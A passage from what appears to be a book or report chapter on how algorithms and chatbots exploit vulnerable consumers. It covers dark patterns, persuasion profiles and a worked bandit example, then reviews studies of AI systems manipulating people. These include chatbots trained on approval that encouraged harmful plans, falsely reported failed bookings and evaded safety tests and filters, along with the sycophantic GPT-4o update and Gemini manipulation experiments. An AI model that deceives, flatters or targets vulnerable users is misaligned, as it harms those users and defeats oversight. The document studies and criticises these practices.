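Some weaknesses are so common that a seller can use them without knowing anything about the customer. Zardiashvili describes several that psychologists have documented. People judge a price by the first figure they hear (anchoring), draw different conclusions from the same facts when they are worded differently (framing), and assume something is right because others are doing it (social proof). A shop that charges $9.99 relies on customers seeing the price as closer to nine dollars than to ten.

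Other vulnerabilities are specific to a person or a moment. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, points out that even well-known biases affect some people more than others. In the experiments that established them, some participants showed no effect at all. A person's susceptibility also changes with mood, health and time of day.

An inspector can often find a trick that relies on a shared bias just by using the app, because every user sees it. The inspector has to compare what different users received, and when, to find a trick that relies on a particular user's loneliness or on people's tiredness at different hours.

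The same screen can affect some people more than others. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a dubious identity-protection plan. They tested the effect of dark patterns, which are interface designs that confuse people or make it hard for them to do what they want. Of the participants given a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3 percent signed up, compared with 25.8 percent of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9 percent of those shown aggressive ones. When shown the mild versions, participants with less education signed up significantly more often than the well educated. The aggressive versions provoked a strong backlash but the mild ones did not, so a company could not rely on complaints to reveal them.

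Their second experiment compared tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it harder to refuse worked especially well, but messages telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups. The shopping app's words "before it is too late" may therefore have little effect, and its message may succeed because of the late hour instead. Or the words may strongly affect only a few people. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) does list pressure selling, along with subscription traps, among the practices more likely to harm consumers in vulnerable circumstances.

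### Working back from behaviour

Psychologists usually discover biases one at a time, by suspecting one and testing for it. Calo explained how a company could instead work backwards from its records. It would model what a rational customer would do, search millions of transactions for departures from the model, and note the circumstances in which they occurred. It would then make its offer when those circumstances recurred.

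Calo concedes that the first step may not be feasible, since what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one. But a company can instead learn how a customer usually behaves, notice when she does something unusual that makes the company money, and record the time, the place and anything else that might be relevant. In Calo's imaginary case, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and a jeweller can profit from this without knowing why.

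Such a search finds profitable behaviour, not all of which comes from weakness. Some people who buy after a power cut, for example, may have good reasons. Someone other than the company has to distinguish them from the rest, because the company has no need to.

A company can also lead people to disclose their weaknesses. Calo cites experiments in which participants admitted to more misconduct on a casual-looking website than on a formal one, and were more willing to answer a computer's personal question if it first gave a fact about itself. A company could use the same methods to learn what makes a person afraid or impulsive, then sell the answers or use them to draw out more. Calo calls this disclosure ratcheting. Brokers were already selling "sucker lists" of people whom analysts had classed as vulnerable, such as the elderly.

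A persuasion profile is a more systematic record, which estimates how strongly each of several tactics will affect a particular person. A system can build one by trying the tactics in turn, such as citing an expert's recommendation, a product's popularity or its scarcity, and recording the responses. In *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (2010), Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles discussed the ethics of this practice, and their main worry was that a profile can be used for any end. A record that someone gives in to scarcity could help to sell her insurance as well as books, whereas a record of what she likes to read helps mainly to sell books. Experiments are needed to measure how much a company gains by matching tactics to people.

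Companies can have persuasion profiles without calling them that. The shopping app's estimates for its two messages amount to a persuasion profile with two tactics.

### Moods and moments

In 2013 a marketing study reported that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and advised companies to concentrate on these "prime vulnerability moments" when selling beauty products. The method is crude because it treats all women alike and relies only on the day and time. Calo imagined a more precise version, in which a doughnut shop texts a man who is trying not to snack at the moment he is least able to resist.

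Calo based this example on research suggesting that willpower runs down with use during the day, but when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment from that research in 2016, they found almost no effect. The doughnut shop does not need the theory to be true, because if the man tends to give in at four in the afternoon, his purchase records will show it.

The best-known report of a platform detecting such moments concerns Facebook. In May 2017 *The Australian* described a leaked document by two of the company's Australian executives. According to the document, Facebook could work out from posts, photos and other activity when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used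 anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not followed the company's review process. In a 2019 article on online manipulation, Susser and colleagues listed advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers first among their cases of troubling influence.

The document and the reply can both be true, since a company can detect insecurity and advertise that ability to clients without selling access to insecure teenagers. In April 2025 a former Facebook executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, went further, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers. In one of her examples, a girl deleting a selfie could signal a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. There is therefore stronger public evidence that Facebook could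 detect these moods than that anyone used them to sell things.

*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of system that infer emotion. One uses facial expressions, voice or wearable sensors, and the other uses what people write, post and look at. Carmakers and toymakers have adopted the first kind, and Amazon's patents describe voice assistants that use emotion to tailor advertisements. Critics doubt that these systems are accurate, and some doubt that anyone can infer emotion in this way at all. Bakir and colleagues concluded that the manipulative effects of both kinds are unknown or unclear. Large majorities in their survey of 2,068 UK adults were nevertheless concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to a child's emotions.

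Inaccurate inferences give users only limited protection. A shop that misjudges most of its users' moods loses little, because those users will mostly ignore the message, and it still reaches the few whom it judged correctly. In conversation, a system may not have to infer much, because users can reveal their vulnerabilities themselves. If someone tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she cannot sleep and that her husband has left, the next reply can make use of that information.

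### If everyone is vulnerable

On these accounts, almost everyone is vulnerable. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) concludes that most consumers, if not all, may now experience vulnerability. One objection is that a concept this broad does not single out anyone for protection.

Medical research offers a precedent for classifying people as vulnerable. The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out ethical principles for research in the United States, named groups that needed special attention, including the very sick and people in institutions. According to Rogers and colleagues, critics later complained that the category had grown to include nearly everyone, so researchers could no longer use it to identify what a particular group needed. The critics also said it encouraged researchers to treat whole groups as incapable of looking after themselves.

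Helberger and colleagues reply that although anyone can be vulnerable, people are not all equally vulnerable, or vulnerable all the time. One person may give in when an app reveals what her friends have bought, while another may be misled by a prominent button. People also differ in how well they understand the service and can resist it. Goodin similarly answered that his principle is first of all an argument for helping those in dire need. The OECD proposes measures both for specific groups and for all consumers.

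These replies succeed only if one follows Goodin's requirement to state to whom a person is vulnerable, and in what respect. "Vulnerable consumer" means almost nothing on its own, whereas "likely to spend more than she can afford if this shop messages her after midnight" describes a limited set of people, even if nobody yet knows who they are. That set also includes some people whom a list of vulnerable groups would leave out, such as a healthy, well-paid man in the week after his wife's funeral. The disadvantage is that finding out who overspends after midnight takes an investigation, while anyone can check a person's age.

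### The paradox of protection

A company that has to protect vulnerable people may first have to find out who they are. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership raised this objection to the European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026). An advertisement may be a problem only for people struggling with an addiction, for example. To avoid showing it to them, companies might collect or infer data about users' health, income and psychology, and keep doing so because people's health and finances change. Companies would also have less reason to adopt privacy technologies that hide this information from them. The Centre is a think tank funded by companies, many of which the act would affect, but this does not determine whether its argument is sound.

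The objection is strongest against rules that require companies to treat named groups differently, and much weaker against rules about practices. A ban on false deadlines, for example, protects the people who would have believed them without anyone having to identify those people. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership itself recommends defining unfair practices more clearly. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, want a much more ambitious law, but they too ask for bans on manipulative design that protect all users regardless of age. They would also require companies to show that their designs do not exploit vulnerability. To show this, companies might need some data on how different people respond to different designs, but they could get it from a study of volunteers without keeping a permanent file on every customer.

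Sometimes the company already has the information it would need to protect users. If the shopping app can identify tired users to sell to them, it can also use that information to leave them alone. But it then has to keep a record of who is easily influenced when tired, and a later manager could use that record to sell to them.

A rule that needs no record is often safer. For example, a company could send nobody a pressing message between eleven at night and seven in the morning, although some night workers would lose a prompt they like. Users can also declare a weakness themselves, as gamblers do when they ask a betting site to exclude them, and the company then has to store only the request.

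Neither method helps a man with early dementia who orders the same kettle every week in the middle of the afternoon. His orders break no general rule, and he will not declare a problem he has not noticed. To protect him, the shop has to look for a pattern in his purchases and draw a conclusion about his mind. The paradox is real here, and the shop has to weigh the intrusion against the harm.

### Taking an inventory

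An inventory shows which vulnerabilities a system could use, before anyone asks whether it does use them. It has three steps.

1. List the signals. These include what the system records, what other departments hold, what the company buys from outside and what users volunteer.
2. Beside each signal, and each likely combination of signals, write the states that it may reveal, together with the innocent explanations. Include states that nobody at the company has named.
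3. List what the system can do in response. It may be able to change the wording, the hour, the price, the order of the options or the number of reminders. Note which of these could work on which state.

A system can use a vulnerability if it has a signal that correlates with the vulnerability and an action that exploits it. The shopping app can vary only the message and its timing, so it can use few vulnerabilities.

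| Signal | State it may reveal | Innocent explanation | What the app can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity after midnight | Tiredness or insomnia | Night work | Send the pressing message at that hour |
| Repeated views of one item without buying | An effort to resist | Comparing prices | Send either message while the user is undecided |
| Purchases soon after pressing messages | Susceptibility to urgency | Glad of the prompt | Send more pressing messages |
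| A sudden change in what the user looks at | Illness, pregnancy or bereavement | Buying for someone else | Change which message it sends, and when |

The app cannot change its prices for individual users, so it cannot exploit someone who does not know what a thing usually costs. Its users also do not type anything about their feelings. It has the most influence over users who show both the first and third signals, because they are awake after midnight and have bought after urgent messages before.

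The algorithm can use the hour and the purchases to single out tired people, even though nothing in the app's data is labelled "tired". The missing label is therefore not proof that the company does not target them, though the company might present it that way. For the same reason, the second step has to include states that nobody has named.

Records of returned goods, which another department of the shop may hold, may help to tell grateful night workers from people who regret their purchases. People also return things because the size is wrong, but if the goods are similar, wrong sizes should be about equally common after either message. If the same users return such goods more often after the late-night message than after the plain reminder, regret is the more likely explanation.

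## How a learning system comes to exploit a vulnerable minority

The shopping app holds data that correlate with tiredness, and it can send a message that may work on tired people. Whether it will use the data to target the message at tired people depends on how it learns. It may do so even if everyone at the company would object.

### The learning rule

The app uses a contextual bandit, the type of algorithm that arranges Target's product pages. For each kind of user, it usually sends the message it estimates will sell best, but sometimes it sends one at random to check its estimates.

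Let x stand for what the app has measured about the user and the situation, such as the hour and past purchases. Let Q(x, a) be the app's current estimate of the probability that a user of kind x will buy after receiving message a. The simplest version of the rule is:

a = argmax Q(x, a) with probability 1 − ε, and a = a random message with probability ε

"Argmax" picks out the message with the largest estimate. The small number ε (epsilon), such as 0.1, sets how often the app experiments. After each message the app records a reward r, which is 1 if the user buys and 0 if not, and corrects its estimate:

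new Q(x, a) = old Q(x, a) + (r − old Q(x, a)) / n

Here n is the number of times the app has sent that message to users of that kind, including this time. The formula keeps a running average. If three of the first nine night-time users bought after the pressing message, the estimate is 0.33. If the tenth does not buy, it falls to 0.30.

Commercial systems refine this rule. Target's, for example, adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried. An app that measures dozens of things about each user cannot keep a separate average for every combination, so it has to fit a statistical model that predicts purchases from all of them at once. But every version compares only how often the messages sell, without measuring why people buy.

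### What 200 users are worth

Suppose that 200 of the app's 10,000 users are vulnerable to the pressing late-night message, meaning that it often gets them to buy things they would not have bought after a night's sleep. The plain reminder sells to 5 percent of users in both groups. The pressing message puts most people off and sells to only 3 percent of ordinary users, but to 30 percent of vulnerable ones. The table gives the expected sales when the app sends each user one message.

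| Who receives what | Sales to 9,800 ordinary users | Sales to 200 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the reminder | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Everyone gets the pressing message | 294 | 60 | 354 |
| Vulnerable users get the pressing message, the rest get the reminder | 490 | 60 | 550 |

An app that treats all users alike drops the pressing message, because it makes 354 sales with it and 500 without it. The vulnerable users are safe because they are so few that the app would gain less from them than it would lose on everyone else. Once the app can tell them apart, it avoids that loss by sending the pressing message only to those 200, and makes 550 sales.

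All 50 extra sales come from 2 percent of the users. A manager who looks at the totals sees sales rise by a tenth. The other 9,800 users have nothing new to complain about, since they still get the plain reminder.

One employee wrote two messages, another set purchases as the algorithm's reward, and a third gave it the time of day and each user's history. These are ordinary decisions, and nobody chose to exploit anyone. The 200 users receive the same messages whether or not the result counts as manipulation, which depends on whether the definition used requires intent.

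The app learns this quickly. With ε at 0.1 and two messages to choose from, it sends the pressing message to about 5 percent of users even while its estimates favour the reminder. That is 10 of the 200 vulnerable users in each round, of whom about 3 buy. After ten rounds it has sent them 100 pressing messages and made about 30 sales, where the reminder would have made 5. Because the app keeps experimenting after that, it would make about 538 sales per round instead of 550.

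This assumes that the app can identify the 200 perfectly, which no real system could do, but it only needs to find a group in which enough users are vulnerable. If a share p of the group is vulnerable, the pressing message sells to (3 + 27p) percent of users, which exceeds the reminder's 5 percent when p is above about 7.4 percent. Suppose 1,000 users are active after midnight and 150 of them are vulnerable. The reminder would make 50 sales and the pressing message about 70, so the app makes more money by sending all 1,000 the pressing message, even though 850 of them are not vulnerable.

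The app exploits a minority only if the exploitative message outsells the honest one in some group that its data can pick out. If the pressing message sold to only 4 percent of vulnerable people, the rule would have the app send them the reminder like everyone else. The figures here are invented, so only evidence from real people could show whether an exploitative message ever does outsell an honest one in such a group.

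### Steering people in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an "adversary", a program that learned to steer players in three simple games. It needed far too much practice to learn on people directly, so the researchers first recorded people playing each game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their next move. The adversary practised on this network, and the researchers then tested it on volunteers recruited online.

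In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to make players prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply make the target pay more often. The 157 players chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference.

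In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square until the player chose it consistently. It then used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. One simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards just after those tries.

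The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 percent, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how the current player was doing. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where players in the earlier recordings had made more errors. It identified this bad time from records of behaviour alone, as the shopping app might identify midnight.

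In the third game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. When trained to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once the player was investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method, changing only the reward, to train a version to equalize the two sides' earnings, and this version narrowed the gap.

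These games were played for cents, and the extra errors in the second game were few. The researchers also gave the adversary the goal of steering people, whereas the shopping company gave its app only the goal of selling. But the training method carries over to commercial systems. Recordings of ordinary play were enough to find the players' weaknesses, so a company could use ordinary customer records to model its customers and train a program on that model before trying anything on the customers themselves.

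But the records have to come from similar players. The adversary did better against the artificial player (76.4 percent) than against people, but when Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on human data and set it against a standard learning algorithm, it moved the algorithm's choices only to 55.2 percent.

### Chatbots rewarded for approval

The shopping app can choose only between messages that somebody wrote, but a language model writes its own, so it can arrive at tactics that nobody at the company has thought of.

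In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (November 2024) trained chatbots to win users' approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. Training then made responses like the best-rated ones more likely and responses like the worst-rated ones less likely. It used only the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, because companies get such feedback from real users for free.

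The researchers used four settings. At first, all the simulated users were what they call gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could lead them to give positive feedback.

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a plan to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and users gave poor ratings if they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip.
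- In advice conversations, users were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could arise only through chance variation in the chatbot's responses, and its earlier safety training worked against most of what it learned.

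Then they made the therapy setting more realistic by adding users who gave good ratings to good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the same proportion as in the shopping app, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while advising the others properly. It distinguished the two groups using background notes on each user's character. The notes for gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which seems to make them easy to identify, but the result held in a further test in which the notes did not imply this.

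Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Even the chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than before training. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, any difference disappeared. This makes sense, since a general test contains few conversations with a dependent user who wants permission to take drugs. The researchers compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model and that only certain inputs set off, though here it arose from training without an attacker.

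The researchers also let a chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even if it had to misread the user's situation. The researchers had not trained it to reason this way, and they warn that such written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. A judge should therefore give little weight to a chatbot's own account of why it treats some users differently.

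### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. First, they mixed standard examples of safe and unsafe responses into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the chatbots' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

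Next they had another language model read the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried guiding this model with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to catch, because a friend might sincerely ask the same question. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still produced plainly harmful replies after learning only from the borderline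 conversations that had passed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success, and that rewarding models for true statements can end up rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

### The objection that the users were simulated

The users in these conversations were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to like harmful answers. A critic can therefore say that the chatbots merely learned what the experiment rewarded. Williams and colleagues partly concede this, calling the advice setting unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly for the user.

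They mainly reply that the argument depends only on a small minority of real users giving such ratings some of the time. People like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer before they see its consequences, and they often cannot see what the system has done on their behalf. The researchers also point to an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. A direct test on real users would have been expensive, and it is hard to see how anyone could ethically test the therapy setting on people with drug problems.

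The reply answers the objection that gameable users are a fiction, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how consistently they reward bad advice. Simulated users rate every conversation according to their instructions, while real users seldom rate one and may do so for any number of reasons. A real system would have to find the pattern in much sparser and noisier data.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a follow-up experiment, also with simulated users, to examine how far the result depends on the model and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, they trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the four settings, with half of the users gameable. They measured how much more each model encouraged harm or echoed political views with gameable users than with the others.

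In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less. The correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The therapy instructions cast the model as a therapist and described the vulnerable users as easily persuaded. The advice setting included no such warning, so the model had to infer from users' writing style that they wanted approval. When the researchers added the warnings to the advice setting and removed the differences in writing style, the results moved close to those for therapy. Larger models seem more likely to heed an explicit warning, but also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated need.

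Real services are more like the advice setting in this respect, because they are rarely told explicitly that a user is easily influenced. The models in the experiment were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the trend may not continue in the largest models.

The experiment also gives some grounds for hope. Two models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did, which suggests that the larger models' safety training protected them in the therapy setting. Models also never had to do harm to earn reward. In the therapy and advice settings, for example, asking the user a question also raised a model's ratings.

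But Eshuijs and colleagues could not tell in advance which models would go wrong. Three models from one family began by treating the two kinds of user alike, yet one of them ended up worse than the smaller models in the family. Most existing safety tests did not predict the outcome either. A test of sycophancy predicted it well in the advice setting, but not in the therapy setting.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

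On 24 April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to replace it with the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

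In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

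OpenAI later explained why it had missed the problem. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the metrics are good.

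The company recognised the problem within days of the release because the update's flattery was common rather than targeted. If a chatbot had behaved this way with only one user in fifty, the other 49 would have had nothing to report, and the average over all users in a trial would hardly have changed.

### Training on real users' feedback

In 2025, Meta published the results of training a chatbot on feedback from real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users of its assistant can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. It then released three versions of the chatbot to users, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

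With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent compared with a version trained without this reward, and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With a larger weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 in every 100,000 replies, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the larger weight said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.7 percent, and in some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Nobody had planned this. The algorithm had found a correlation between goodbyes and hearts and used it, as the bandit would.

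Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a more cheerful tone, and they did not investigate whether it harmed anyone or whether particular users were more susceptible. But people are likely to reveal what troubles them in these conversations, so a system that learns from hearts learns most from the ones in which users are most exposed.

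In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for harm more directly. They searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In ordinary use, fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe risk, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

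In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Users who had apparently taken on false beliefs also gave better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. This fits the worry about ratings that come too early, since the users who approved had not discovered that anything was wrong. But users chose whether to give a rating, and no one knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

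Ratings like these commonly affect a chatbot through a preference model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer and then use to reward the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected responses were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as responses picked without the model. So this preference model neither encouraged the risky behaviour, as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have, nor reduced it.

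*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the simple story that people teach chatbots to flatter them. In three large collections of human preferences between chatbot responses, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but by small margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

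The averages hide large variations, however. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses, the difference rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an unjustified claim about morals or a personal relationship. In a collection that drew on annotators from five countries and aimed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. How much agreement a chatbot learns from feedback therefore depends on who gives the feedback, on what subject, and how the developer asked for it.

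Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger effect at a later stage, when a finished chatbot receives information about its user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile plays the same role as the x in the bandit's rule. The bandit has to learn from many purchases how to use x, but these models became more agreeable as soon as they had a description of the user, without further training.

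## Testing whether a system manipulates people

Experiments with simulated users can show how a system might learn to exploit people, but testing a working system requires examining what it sends to real people and how they respond.

### Process and outcome

Manipulation can harm people in two ways. Process harm is the wrong done by trying to manipulate someone, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. A shopper who sees through a false deadline and closes the app suffers only process harm, while one who believes it and spends the rent money suffers both.

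*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity (how often a system uses manipulative tactics) as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change) as a proxy for outcome harm. Anyone with a record of the messages can measure propensity, even before the system is launched, but measuring efficacy requires human participants and a comparison group.

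Efficacy and propensity are both imperfect measures of manipulation. Efficacy includes honest persuasion, since a good argument also changes minds, and the change may not harm the person. Propensity depends on a list of tactics drawn up in advance, which can miss manipulation. For example, if a shopping app sends a late-night message about an offer that really does end at midnight, the message might contain none of the listed tactics, because the problem is its timing and the choice of recipient.

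### Nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest turned over static cards with arguments on them. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences, one of which involved money:

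- In the policy experiments, they could give up part of a bonus to a campaigning group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice.
- In health, they compared two food supplements and could trade part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the groups, the funds and the supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

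The model was told either to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative cues, or to pursue it without deceiving anyone or making things up. A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. When the instructions called for cues, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one. The model also used cues without being told to, in 8.8 percent of replies under the other instructions.

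The table shows how many of the participants who had started on the other side changed sides, and how many participants committed money. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Static cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
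| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative instructions as with the cards, and 3.1 times as high with the hidden goal alone. The odds of staking money were only 1.5 and 1.4 times as high, respectively. In public policy, the odds of changing sides roughly doubled, but the small rise in donations may be due to chance. In health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and on one measure it did worse, because fewer people who already leaned its way became much firmer in their view.

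Using manipulative cues more often did not reliably increase the model's influence. In the policy conversations, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but none of the four efficacy measures differed significantly between the two versions of the model. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, two of them in health.

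Participants were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's vulnerability rose steadily with the intensity of manipulation in a study of 120 participants. But it gives the correlation as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, so the result deserves little weight.

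Comparing the model with cards does not isolate manipulation, because a model in conversation can also answer a person's questions and objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. The cards also differed between topics. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, changed more minds than the others, which makes the model look weaker in health.

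The count of cues may also be inaccurate, because the rating model correctly rated about 95 percent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set. The model also rated only the policy conversations. The results may not hold everywhere, since participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The main limitation for judging an adaptive system is that Gemini did not learn from its participants. It followed instructions to argue for one side and could not identify which participants were easily influenced and concentrate on them.

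### Cambridge Analytica and psychological targeting

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much more persuasive a message is when it is tailored to its reader. Most of the public heard of the idea through Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of a model that could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz that most of them had never taken. The company had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, and some commentators concluded that its profiles had helped him win the presidency.

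No good evidence supports that conclusion. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used widely available methods, and that people inside it had worried about the gap between its claims and its practice. Taking the data was wrong in any case, but that is not evidence of how well the advertisements worked.

The most cited evidence for psychological targeting comes from academic research, a set of field experiments with Facebook advertisements that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. In one experiment, they wrote separate beauty advertisements for extraverts and introverts, and aimed each set at women who had liked pages popular with either group. Women were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their presumed personality. The campaign reached some 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases,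 or about one for every 8,000 people, so even a large relative gain added few buyers.

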